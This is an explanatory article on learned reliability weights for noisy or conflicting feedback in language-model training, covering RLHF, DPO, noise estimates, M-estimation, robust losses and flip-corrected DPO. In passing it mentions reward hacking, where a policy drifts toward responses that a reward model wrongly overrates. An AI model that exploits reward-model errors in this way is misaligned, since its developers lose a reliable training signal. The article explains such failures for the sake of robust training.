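# Learned Reliability Weights for Noisy or Conflicting Feedback in AI Training

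## What a reliability weight is and where training uses one

Developers train AI systems, especially language models, partly on feedback about how good their responses are. This feedback comes from people, from other AI models acting as judges, from reward models (which predict how good a response is) and from automatic checks such as test suites for code. A feedback source is anything that supplies feedback repeatedly, and a measurement is one piece of its feedback, such as a score or a comparison of two responses. Sources make mistakes, and they contradict one another and sometimes themselves. A reliability weight is a number, estimated from data, that sets how much a source or a single measurement counts in training. A measurement has its full effect at a weight of 1 and no effect at 0.

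### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. Raters then compare pairs of the model's responses, since choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The developers fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well.

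Fitting a reward model to choices takes some assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the hidden quality scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. This rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot reveal an absolute level of quality. Under the model, a rater picks the worse response 27% of the time at a gap of 1, even when nothing has gone wrong. The plain version uses the same probabilities for every rater, whether a careful expert or a bored amateur.

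Training fits the reward model by maximising the sum of $\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded comparisons. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the policy's starting model. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards reward hacking, where responses score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

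Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(g), \qquad g = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. The quantity $g$ is the margin: how strongly the current model favours the chosen response over the rejected one, on the log-odds scale and relative to the reference. The gradient, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, write out, contains the factor $\sigma(-g)$. That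 factor is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Other things equal, then, a pair whose label contradicts the current model pushes about seven times as hard as a pair whose label fits it. This is what one wants when the model is wrong. When the label is wrong, training puts its greatest effort into learning a mistake.

A reliability weight multiplies the loss on a comparison, so training minimises $\sum_i w_i L_i$ instead of the plain sum of losses, where $w_i$ is the weight of comparison $i$ and $L_i$ is its loss. The same change works when fitting a reward model. During reinforcement learning, weights can also combine the scores of several reward models or judges into one reward.

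### Why measurements conflict

Measurements conflict for at least five reasons: random slips, lasting bias, systematic reversal, real differences in what people want, and shared error. These can look much alike in the recorded data, but they need different treatment.

Random rating errors have no preferred direction, so enough repetition averages them out, but individual errors can be large. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also compared 683 pairs of near-identical items in the same dataset, PRISM, with both items in a pair scored by the same person. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. Raters are especially inconsistent on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026),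 ten people repeated their judgements after three days, and their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Raters also don't reliably notice wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly showed 50 participants the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. The participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

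Lasting bias pushes ratings the same way every time, so repetition only makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common forms: longer answers look more helpful, and fluent answers win even when they are wrong. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested AI judges for bias toward length by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padding each with a rephrased copy of its own list. Every judge tested sometimes preferred the padded version, GPT-4 much less often than the others. Slips and bias can also occur together. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters of a second dataset, PluriHarms, by consistency, the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore changed the results as well as reducing noise, and it flipped the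 majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Systematic reversal means that a source is wrong more often than right. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human comparisons on two robot-hand datasets contradicted the task's true reward 60% and 55% of the time. Flipping every label from a source that is wrong 60% of the time makes it right 60% of the time, so it is more useful than a source that is wrong half the time, whose labels carry no information. A weight that cannot fall below zero discards this information, though flipping the labels safely requires some outside knowledge of the truth. Software errors can also reverse labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-written ratings, that went unnoticed for months. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

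Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why. Differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of the cases, while errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed, played a part in only 14% and 24%. Over 75% of the disagreements had to do with matters such as taste or a prompt that left the task open. In such cases, giving the dissenting rater a low weight favors one preference over another rather than correcting an error.

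Shared errors are the hardest to detect, because sources that make the same error agree with each other. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched HelpSteer2 for faulty answers among those with a perfect helpfulness score. An AI arbitrator confirmed 18 of 70 suspicious cases as faulty, including some with invented citations and wrong calendar dates. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that raters favour fluent, well-formatted fabrications. If so, when two raters fall for the same fabrication, a method that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will give more weight to both.

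### How noisy preference data are

Papers often estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives this as the share that may be corrupted or inconsistent. It cites *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which based the estimate on a table of published rates for human raters, AI judges and reward models.

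The table mixes different quantities. Its entry for human raters, 19–37%, comes from the MT-Bench study of AI judges, where 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, agreed with one another on 81% of votes excluding ties and 63% including them. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the range, so it measures how often two fairly expert people disagree, not how often either is wrong. If two raters err independently, each with probability $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a 19% disagreement rate implies that each errs about 11% of the time. If they share errors, disagreement understates the error rate instead.

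The numbers vary by method, even for a single dataset. The most studied dataset is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspect labels in HH-RLHF.

| Source | What it counted in HH-RLHF | Share |
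|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Random training pairs whose label an AI arbitrator faulted | 14.9% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Mislabelled pairs, inferred from a noise-resistant version of DPO | about 25% |
| Pan and colleagues | Samples that Cleanlab flagged | 39% |
| Wu | Choices by new raters that differed from the existing label | 43.9% |

The 20–40% range is best read as a rough rate of conflict, not a count of proven errors. The rate of error could be lower or higher, depending on how much error the sources share. The arbitrator's verdict depends on which arbitrator is used. When Song and colleagues gave test pairs to three AI models from different companies, any two models agreed on only 60–68% of them. Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate may be low, because their method at its default setting reported 24% on film-review data in which they had flipped 40% of the labels, although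 it was close to exact in their dialogue tests. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples in a dataset with 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have judged each response on its own, and a response can win its comparison without being good. Estimates for UltraFeedback also vary. Cleanlab flagged 6% of it, while *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites only 59–68% human agreement with its labels.

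Added noise does more harm when the labels are already noisy. Gao and colleagues corrupted the labels from a trusted reward model at chosen rates, trained small language models on them with DPO, and measured how often the trained models beat the starting model. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

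They also found that the type of noise made no significant difference at a given rate, but all their types were random, and no pair's label was more likely to be wrong than right. Wu instead reversed every label in a chosen group of pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gap nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gap left it mostly intact. An overall noise rate doesn't show which labels are wrong, which is a good reason to want weights finer than one number per dataset. The gain can still be modest. When Song and colleagues repaired the faulty training labels they had found in HH-RLHF and retrained, accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%.

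### What a weight attaches to

A weight can belong to a single measurement, to a source, or to a source on a certain kind of item. A misclick justifies a low weight on one comparison but is little evidence about the rater's reliability, whereas a rater who clicks at random should get a low weight on every comparison. The RE-PO method estimates the probability that each label is correct, and calculates each rater's reliability as the average of those probabilities over the labels they gave.

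Separate weights for each kind of item suit a source that is reliable on only some kinds. With tied votes excluded, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with the MT-Bench labellers 85% of the time, slightly more often than the labellers agreed with one another. But in a test of grading maths it failed in 14 of 20 cases, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. When it first worked out its own answer and then used that as a reference for grading, it failed in only 3. A single weight for GPT-4 would be too low for general conversation or too high for maths.

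Finer weights need more data. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time and someone checks 20 of their labels against known answers. The accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If those 20 labels are split evenly over four kinds of item, the estimate for each kind has a standard error of about 18 points, which is too large to distinguish this rater from one who labels by coin flip.

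### The simplest case: inverse-variance weighting

Take two sources that score the same response. Both are right on average and their errors are independent, but the careful source has a standard error of 1 and the rough source a standard error of 2. Give the careful score weight $w$ and the rough score weight $1-w$. The variance of the combined score is

$$w^2 \cdot 1 + (1-w)^2 \cdot 4$$

Setting the derivative, $2w - 8(1-w)$, to zero gives $w = 0.8$, so the careful source gets a weight of 0.8 and the rough one 0.2. The combined variance is $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8$. A plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is higher than the variance of 1 from using the careful source alone. If the careful source gives a score of 6 and the rough one a 9, the weighted average is 6.6 and the plain average is 7.5. The same rule holds for any number of sources, with each weighted in proportion to one over its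 variance.

This calculation assumes that the variances are known, neither source is biased, their errors are independent, and the sources do not react to the weights. Someone who mixes up the two variances and assigns 0.2 to the careful source and 0.8 to the other gets a combined variance of 2.6, about twice that of the plain average. If the careful source scores 2 points too high on average, the expected squared error of the weighted score is 3.36, against 2.25 for the plain average, because the weighting favors the biased source. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weights would be 1 for the careful source and 0 for the other. Sources can also react to the weights. A rater whose pay depends on their weight has a reason to work out what raises it, and training can lead a policy to responses that a heavily weighted reward model overrates.

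The later sections remove these assumptions one by one, starting with the assumption that variances are known. M-estimation instead sets a measurement's weight from its residual, the gap between the measurement and the current fit's prediction.

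## Weighting measurements by the size of their residuals: M-estimation

Suppose five raters score one response 6.8, 7.0, 7.1, 7.3 and 2.0. Inverse-variance weighting cannot help, because the raters' variances are unknown. But four of the scores lie within half a point of each other and the fifth is about five points away, which is some evidence that the fifth is wrong. M-estimation uses such distances to set each score's weight.

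The mean of the five scores is 6.04, lower than any of the four that agree. The mean minimises the sum of squared residuals, and it is the best estimate when errors follow a normal distribution. *Robust Estimation and Applications in Robotics* (Bosse, Agamennoni and Gilitschenski, 2016) points out that an error of five standard deviations has less than a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution. A least-squares fit will therefore move a long way to shrink one large residual. The median of the scores, 7.0, is hardly affected by the stray score, but it is imprecise when all the measurements are good.

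In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Peter Huber (1964, reprinted 1992) looked for something between the two. He supposed that most measurements have normal errors while a small share come from another, unknown distribution, and derived the estimators that do best in the worst such case. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first general mathematical definition of a model that is only approximately valid.

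### From a loss to a weight

An M-estimator of the response's quality is the value $\mu$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \rho(u_i), \qquad u_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score from rater $i$, $s$ is the typical size of an ordinary error, and $\rho$ is a loss function that the analyst chooses. The "M" stands for "maximum-likelihood type", because setting $\rho$ to minus the logarithm of an error distribution gives the maximum-likelihood estimate for that distribution.

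The derivative of the loss, $\psi = \rho'$, measures how hard a measurement pulls on the estimate. At the minimum the pulls cancel, so $\sum_i \psi(u_i) = 0$. Now define the weight as $w(u) = \psi(u)/u$. The condition becomes $\sum_i w(u_i)(x_i - \mu) = 0$, and solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i w(u_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i w(u_i)}$$

This is a weighted average, but the weights depend on the residuals and the residuals depend on $\mu$. Iteratively reweighted least squares deals with the circularity by going round it:

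1. Take a first estimate, such as the median.
2. Compute each residual, divide it by $s$, and look up its weight.
3. Compute the weighted average with those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

When the aim is to fit a whole model rather than a single number, step 3 becomes a weighted least-squares fit. Nothing else changes.

The scale $s$ must also be robust to outliers. The low score of 2.0 inflates the standard deviation of the five scores to 2.27, so it lies only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean and looks unremarkable. The usual remedy is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the scores' distances from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when errors are normal. Here the distances are 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 5.0, their median is 0.2, and $s = 0.297$.

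The scale $s$ can be zero when ratings are coarse. If the scores were 7, 7, 7, 8 and 2, the median distance would be zero, and the method would give both the 8 and the 2 zero weight. A minimum value for $s$ avoids this, but somebody has to choose it.

Four losses cover most of the ground:

| Loss | $\rho(u)$ | Weight $w(u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | $u^2/2$ | $1$ |
| Absolute | $\lvert u\rvert$ | $1/\lvert u\rvert$ |
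| Huber | $u^2/2$ up to $k$, then $k\lvert u\rvert - k^2/2$ | $1$ up to $k$, then $k/\lvert u\rvert$ |
| Tukey biweight | $\frac{c^2}{6}\left[1-(1-u^2/c^2)^3\right]$ up to $c$, then $c^2/6$ | $(1-u^2/c^2)^2$ up to $c$, then $0$ |

Minimizing squared loss gives the mean, and minimizing absolute loss gives the median. The Huber loss is squared for residuals up to $k$ and absolute for larger ones. The biweight loss levels off at $c$, so making a residual larger than that doesn't increase the loss. Fox and Weisberg (2018) give the customary constants in *Robust Regression in R*, $k = 1.345$ for the Huber loss and $c = 4.685$ for the biweight. Smaller constants resist outliers better but make the estimate less precise when the errors are normal.

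### The five scores worked through

With $s = 0.297$, the Huber threshold is 1.345 × 0.297, or 0.40 points. Starting from the median of 7.0, the four scores that agree all lie within the threshold and get a weight of 1. The score of 2.0 is 5 points away and gets 0.40/5 = 0.08. The weighted average is

$$\frac{28.2 + 0.08 \times 2.0}{4.08} = 6.95$$

where 28.2 is the sum of the four good scores. Another round changes the answer only in the third decimal place.

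The four good scores average 7.05, so the outlier still lowers the estimate by a tenth of a point. Moving the outlier from 2.0 to 1.0 would not lower the estimate further, because the weight falls exactly as fast as the residual grows.

The biweight's cut-off is 4.685 × 0.297, or 1.39 points, so the 2.0 is far outside it and gets zero weight. In the first round, the other four get weights of 0.96, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.91. The estimate moves from 7.0 to 7.047 and then settles at 7.05.

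A good loss function helps little if the scale is badly chosen. If the analyst had used the standard deviation of 2.27 as the scale, the Huber threshold would have been about 3 points and the estimate 6.29.

### Influence, breakdown and efficiency

Statisticians compare these estimators by three properties. The influence function gives how far an infinitesimal share of data at a given point moves the estimate, per unit of that share. For an M-estimator with known scale it is

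$$\text{IF}(x) = \frac{s\,\psi\big((x-\mu)/s\big)}{E[\psi']}$$

so its shape is the shape of $\psi$. For the mean it is simply $x - \mu$. If 1% of the ratings sit 5 points too high, the mean rises by about 0.05, and if they sit 50 points too high it rises by about 0.5. With the Huber loss and normal errors, the same 1% can move the estimate by only about 0.016 standard deviations, wherever it sits.

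The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to the mean. No sensible estimator of a centre has a breakdown point above 50%, because bad data that form a majority could be mistaken for the good data. Ratings on a 1–10 scale are bounded, so they can't move an estimate arbitrarily far, but bad ratings can still distort the mean more easily than the median. With five raters, one can shift the mean by up to 1.8 points, but two cannot push the median outside the range of the other three.

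Protecting the estimate against bad measurements makes it less efficient when there are none. At 95% efficiency, an estimate from 100 measurements is as precise as the mean of 95.

| Estimator | Influence of a very distant score | Largest influence, in standard deviations | Breakdown point | Efficiency with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Grows without limit | Unlimited | One score | 100% |
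| Median | Constant | 1.25 | 50% | 64% |
| Huber, $k = 1.345$ | Constant | 1.64 | 50% | 95% |
| Biweight, $c = 4.685$ | Zero | 1.77 | Near 50% if the good scores cluster | 95% |

The Huber and biweight rows use a scale based on the median absolute deviation. The biweight is redescending, meaning a measurement's influence returns to zero as its residual grows. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) classifies M-estimators by the slope of $\rho$ at large residuals, which is positive for the median and Huber estimators and zero for the biweight.

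The biweight's breakdown point is conditional because a redescending estimate settles where the data are densest. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* shows that the estimate is the highest peak of a smoothed histogram of the data, with the tuning constant setting the width of the smoothing. Suppose three honest raters give scores of 6, 7 and 8, two bad raters both give 2, and the cut-off is 0.9 points. Only one score lies within 0.9 points of 7, but two lie within 0.9 points of 2, so the loss is lowest at 2 even though only 40% of the scores are bad. It is debatable whether this is a failure, since the estimate did find the densest group of scores. With feedback, however, that group may consist of sources that share an error.

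### Learned weights and robust losses are the same thing

The weights can't be learned simply by minimising $\sum_i w_i r_i^2$ over both the estimate and the weights, because setting every weight to zero brings the sum to zero, whatever the estimate is. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this collapse and the standard remedy, which is to add a penalty for low weights.

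Take the penalty $(\sqrt{w} - 1)^2$, which is 0 at full weight and 1 at zero weight. A measurement with residual $r$ (in units of the scale) then contributes

$$\min_{0 \le w \le 1} \left[\, w r^2 + (\sqrt{w} - 1)^2 \,\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $r^2 + 1 - 1/\sqrt{w} = 0$, so the best weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{(1 + r^2)^2}$$

Putting this back into the expression gives

$$\frac{r^2}{(1+r^2)^2} + \frac{r^4}{(1+r^2)^2} = \frac{r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

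The weight no longer appears, and the result is a redescending loss called the Geman-McClure loss. At a residual of 3, squared loss would be 9. Here the weight falls to 0.01, so the weighted squared residual is 0.09 and the penalty is 0.81, for a total of 0.9. No measurement can add more than 1 to the loss, because ignoring it entirely adds a penalty of 1.

The computer-vision researchers Michael Black and Anand Rangarajan showed in 1996 that the conversion works in both directions. cvx-learning's *On the Unification of Line Processes, Outlier Rejection, and Robust Statistics*, a set of study notes on their paper, derives the example above and the reverse route. Write the loss as a function $\phi$ of the squared residual $z = r^2$. If the slope $\phi'(z)$ falls steadily from 1 at $z = 0$ towards 0 as $z$ grows, then a matching penalty exists. The best weight is $\phi'(r^2)$, and the penalty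 at weight $w$ is $\phi(z) - wz$, taken at the $z$ where $\phi'(z) = w$. Different penalties give different losses:

| Penalty on the weight | Best weight | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|
| $(\sqrt{w}-1)^2$ | $1/(1+r^2)^2$ | $r^2/(1+r^2)$ (Geman-McClure) |
| $w - 1 - \log w$ | $1/(1+r^2)$ | $\log(1+r^2)$ (Cauchy) |
| $1 - w + w\log w$ | $e^{-r^2}$ | $1 - e^{-r^2}$ (Welsch) |
| $1 - w$ | $1$ if $r^2 < 1$, otherwise $0$ | $\min(r^2, 1)$ (truncated squares) |

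The last row is the rule that either keeps or discards each measurement. Its weight jumps from 1 to 0, so it does not meet the condition of a steadily falling slope, but the minimisation is easy to check by hand.

Reweighting and minimising a robust loss are therefore two ways to solve the same problem. With a fixed scale, each half of a round of iteratively reweighted least squares minimises the same objective, over either the weights or the estimate, so the total loss never increases. Anyone who learns weights under a penalty like these has also implicitly chosen an influence function.

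Feedback for language models mostly consists of comparisons, for which squared residuals make little sense. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to any non-negative loss $f$. The robust version is $\sigma_c(f)$, where the function $\sigma_c$ (no relation to the logistic function) rises with slope 1 near zero and flattens out. The weight is its slope, $\sigma_c'(f)$. For a label to which the model gives probability $p$, the usual loss is $f = -\log p$. Generalized cross-entropy, a common choice, gives that label a weight of $p^q$ for a constant $q$. At $q = 1$, a label with $p = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.1. In a comparison, the ordinary log loss already has a bounded pull on the margin, much like the Huber loss, and a weight of this kind makes that pull redescend. Some robust versions of DPO use such weights.

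Talak and colleagues interpret each weight as the probability that its measurement is good, and they use this to set the constant $c$. Their algorithm picks the $c$ at which the average weight equals the user's expected share of good data. In the five-score example, the Huber weights average 0.82, close to the true share of good scores, which is four in five. But the 0.08 weight on the score of 2.0 is a by-product of the loss, not a calibrated probability that the score is right.

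Talak and colleagues used the method to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs, and the result was recognisable even with 80% of the training pixels corrupted. This is compatible with the 50% limit, which applies to the worst possible arrangement of bad data. Scattered errors are easier to tolerate because they are not consistent with any single alternative scene. For neural networks in general, Talak and colleagues could not find an explicit relation between the share of bad data and whether training converges.

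If training also learns the shape of the loss, the collapse recurs in another form. Li and colleagues used a family of losses with a shape parameter $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 2$ gives squared loss and lower values flatten the tails. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces the loss on every non-zero residual, so minimising the loss alone would lower $\alpha$ without limit. They therefore added the logarithm of the matching error distribution's normalising constant, which penalises flat tails when most residuals are small.

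They used the resulting estimator in reinforcement learning for mathematics, with a method that credits each response with its reward minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Their version replaces the average by splitting the batch into blocks, fitting a robust centre to each, and taking the median of those centres. After they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards, a small Qwen model trained this way scored 32.5% on the AMC23 mathematics test, against 22.5% for the standard method, a difference of only four problems out of 40. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the gains in six comparisons ranged from zero to 1.6 points. The formula still divides by the ordinary standard deviation, which may limit the benefit. If the five scores above were the rewards in a batch, the standard deviation would be 2.03 with the outlier and 0.18 without it, so one bad reward would still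 shrink the training signal from all the others.

### Several solutions and the starting fit

Squared, absolute and Huber losses are convex, so searching downhill leads to the lowest total loss from any starting point. A redescending loss flattens out at large residuals, so it cannot be convex, and the result can depend on the starting point. For example, if the biweight starts at 2.0 on the five scores, with the scale still fixed at 0.297, the other four scores fall beyond the cut-off and get zero weight, so the estimate stays at 2.0. From a start of 4.5, all five scores get zero weight and the weighted average is undefined.

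Comparing total losses would show that 2.0 is the worse solution. If the maximum loss from one measurement is 1 unit, the total is 4 units at 2.0 and about 1.2 at 7.05. But an algorithm that only takes steps that reduce the loss never compares the two solutions. *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (2026) recommends starting from a robust estimate such as the median, or widening the range over which measurements keep some weight.

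Another remedy, graduated non-convexity, starts with squared loss and gradually changes it into the redescending loss, starting each step from the previous estimate. Li and colleagues fitted their robust centres this way. *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (2010) derives a similar procedure from a probability model in which each measurement is either good or junk. Its algorithm alternates between computing each measurement's probability of being good and re-estimating the centre with those probabilities as weights. Suppose good scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and 10% of scores are junk spread evenly over a 10-point range. A score at the centre then gets a weight of 0.99, one 3 standard deviations away gets 0.57, and one 4 away gets 0.04. These weights therefore redescend too, and the annealing starts with a broad, smooth version of them and gradually sharpens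 it.

Neural network training has no obvious counterpart to the median as a starting point. Early on, the model has large residuals on everything it has not yet learned, including correct feedback about rare or difficult cases. A redescending loss gives that feedback a low weight, which slows the learning that would shrink its residuals. Starting with ordinary training and introducing the weights later reduces this risk but also gives the model time to fit some of the wrong labels.

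### Leverage

M-estimation can also fail to limit the influence of bad data when it fits a model to features of the responses. In regression, a measurement affects a coefficient in proportion to $\psi(u)$ times the value of the feature. A measurement with an extreme feature value has high leverage, so it can have a large effect on the coefficient even when $\psi$ is bounded.

Suppose ratings rise by about one point for every 100 extra words. Four responses are 100 words longer than average and score 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points above average. A fifth is 2,000 words longer and wrongly gets an average score. A least-squares line through the origin then has a slope of 0.01 points per 100 words instead of 1. The bad measurement has a residual of about 0.2, while the good ones have residuals of about 1. Any rule that gives more weight to measurements with smaller residuals would therefore give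 the most weight to the wrong one.

The Huber loss fits these data poorly even with the right scale. If $s$ comes from the four good residuals around the true line, the Huber slope is 0.001, because the capped pulls of the four good measurements together cannot outweigh one measurement with 20 times their leverage. The biweight gives a slope of 1.0 if it starts near the true line, but the slope stays near 0.01 if both the starting point and the scale come from least squares. *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data* (2018) adopts Tukey's biweight partly for this protection against leverage, but notes that the starting point must be chosen carefully.

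MM-estimators compute that starting point as part of the method. They first find a fit with a high breakdown point, which provides the start and the scale, and then refine it with a redescending M-estimator. One option for the first fit is least trimmed squares, which minimises the sum of the smallest half or so of the squared residuals. *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Redescending M-estimators in Linear Models with Increasing Dimension* (2016) explains that the first stage alone cannot combine a high breakdown point with high efficiency, but the two stages together can.

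Fox and Weisberg show the effect on a classic dataset that relates the prestige of 45 occupations to income and education. Least squares gives an income coefficient of 0.60 on the full dataset and 0.87 without ministers and railroad conductors, two occupations that fit the pattern badly. The Huber estimate is 0.70 and the MM-estimate is 0.78, so each recovers part of the difference. Fox and Weisberg advise against fits with a very high breakdown point unless one trusts the model, because such a fit can hide that the model is wrong. With feedback, the measurements that fit badly may be the ones that reveal a quality the reward model cannot represent.

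### Moderate outliers

The biweight's pull rises with the residual before it falls. Its $\psi$ peaks at $c/\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.1 scale units for $c = 4.685$, where it reaches 1.34. That is almost exactly the Huber loss's cap of 1.345. In the five-score example, the peak lies about 0.6 points from the estimate. Replacing the 2.0 with a 6.3, which leaves the scale unchanged, gives these results:

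| Estimator | Fifth score 2.0 | Fifth score 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.04 | 6.90 |
| Median | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Huber | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| Biweight | 7.05 | 6.94 |

The gross outlier has no effect on the biweight, while the moderate one lowers it by 0.11. The method has to let some moderate outliers affect the result, because a score of 6.3 could well be an honest opinion, and a method that discarded it would also discard many good measurements. A rater who knew the method and wanted to lower the result would do best to report about 6.3.

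## Weighting single comparisons in preference training

In the five-score example, the score of 2.0 was about 5 points from the others, which was evidence of an error. A comparison records only which of two responses the rater picked, so the label either matches the current model's preference or contradicts it. The only residual is the margin $g$, which measures how strongly the model favours the response the rater chose. At a margin of −3, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of $\sigma(-3)$, or about 5%.

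Even an honest rater sometimes picks the worse response, so a contradicted label isn't necessarily a mistake in the data. It could also be a flip, which is a label that records the opposite of the rater's honest choice. The two look the same in the data.

### How much one label can reveal

Suppose someone knows the true margin $d$ between two responses, and a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels are flips. The label contradicts $d$. An honest label would do so with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$ and a flipped one with probability $\sigma(|d|)$, so Bayes' rule gives

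$$\text{odds of a flip} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\, e^{|d|}$$

If 20% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts the true margin has a 40% chance of being flipped when that margin is 1, and an 83% chance when it is 3. Below a margin of $\log 4 = 1.39$, such a label is more likely to be genuine than flipped, so the rule that makes the fewest errors flags nothing.

At even prior odds, the error in telling a flip from an honest label is at least

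$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove. That is 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 5% at 3. The bound assumes that the true margins are known, so a method that has to estimate them will usually do worse.

Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder than finding most of them. If all $n$ comparisons have the same margin, the expected number of mistakes is about $n e^{-|d|}$. For 20,000 comparisons, this drops below one only when the margin exceeds $\log 20{,}000 = 9.9$, and at that margin an honest rater would pick the worse response about once in 20,000 tries. Luo and colleagues show that, with probability approaching 1, exact recovery succeeds if every margin is slightly larger than $\log n$ and fails if a fixed share of the margins stays below some constant. The failure condition is the realistic one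 for preference data, which contain many close calls. Collecting several labels per pair, or recording who gave each label, would add evidence.

Close calls also leave little for a weight to do. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the ratio of weights that would make training on noisy labels recover the true preference. If honest raters prefer response A with probability $\eta$ and the noisy labels favour A with probability $q$, a label for A should count

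$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

times as much as a label for B. With 20% flips the ratio is 3.2 when $\eta$ is 0.9, but only 1.2 when $\eta$ is 0.6. The ratio depends on the flip rates as well as on $\eta$, so the margin alone may not be enough to set the weight. The paper therefore suggests a second input for the network that sets the weights: the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards, where DPO's margin uses only their difference.

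### Correcting for one overall flip rate

The earliest corrections did not try to find the flips. They assumed that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being one and changed the loss for all pairs alike. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains on each pair in both directions. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. With $L(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$,

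$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)L(g) + \varepsilon L(-g), \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(g) - \varepsilon L(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the true labels.

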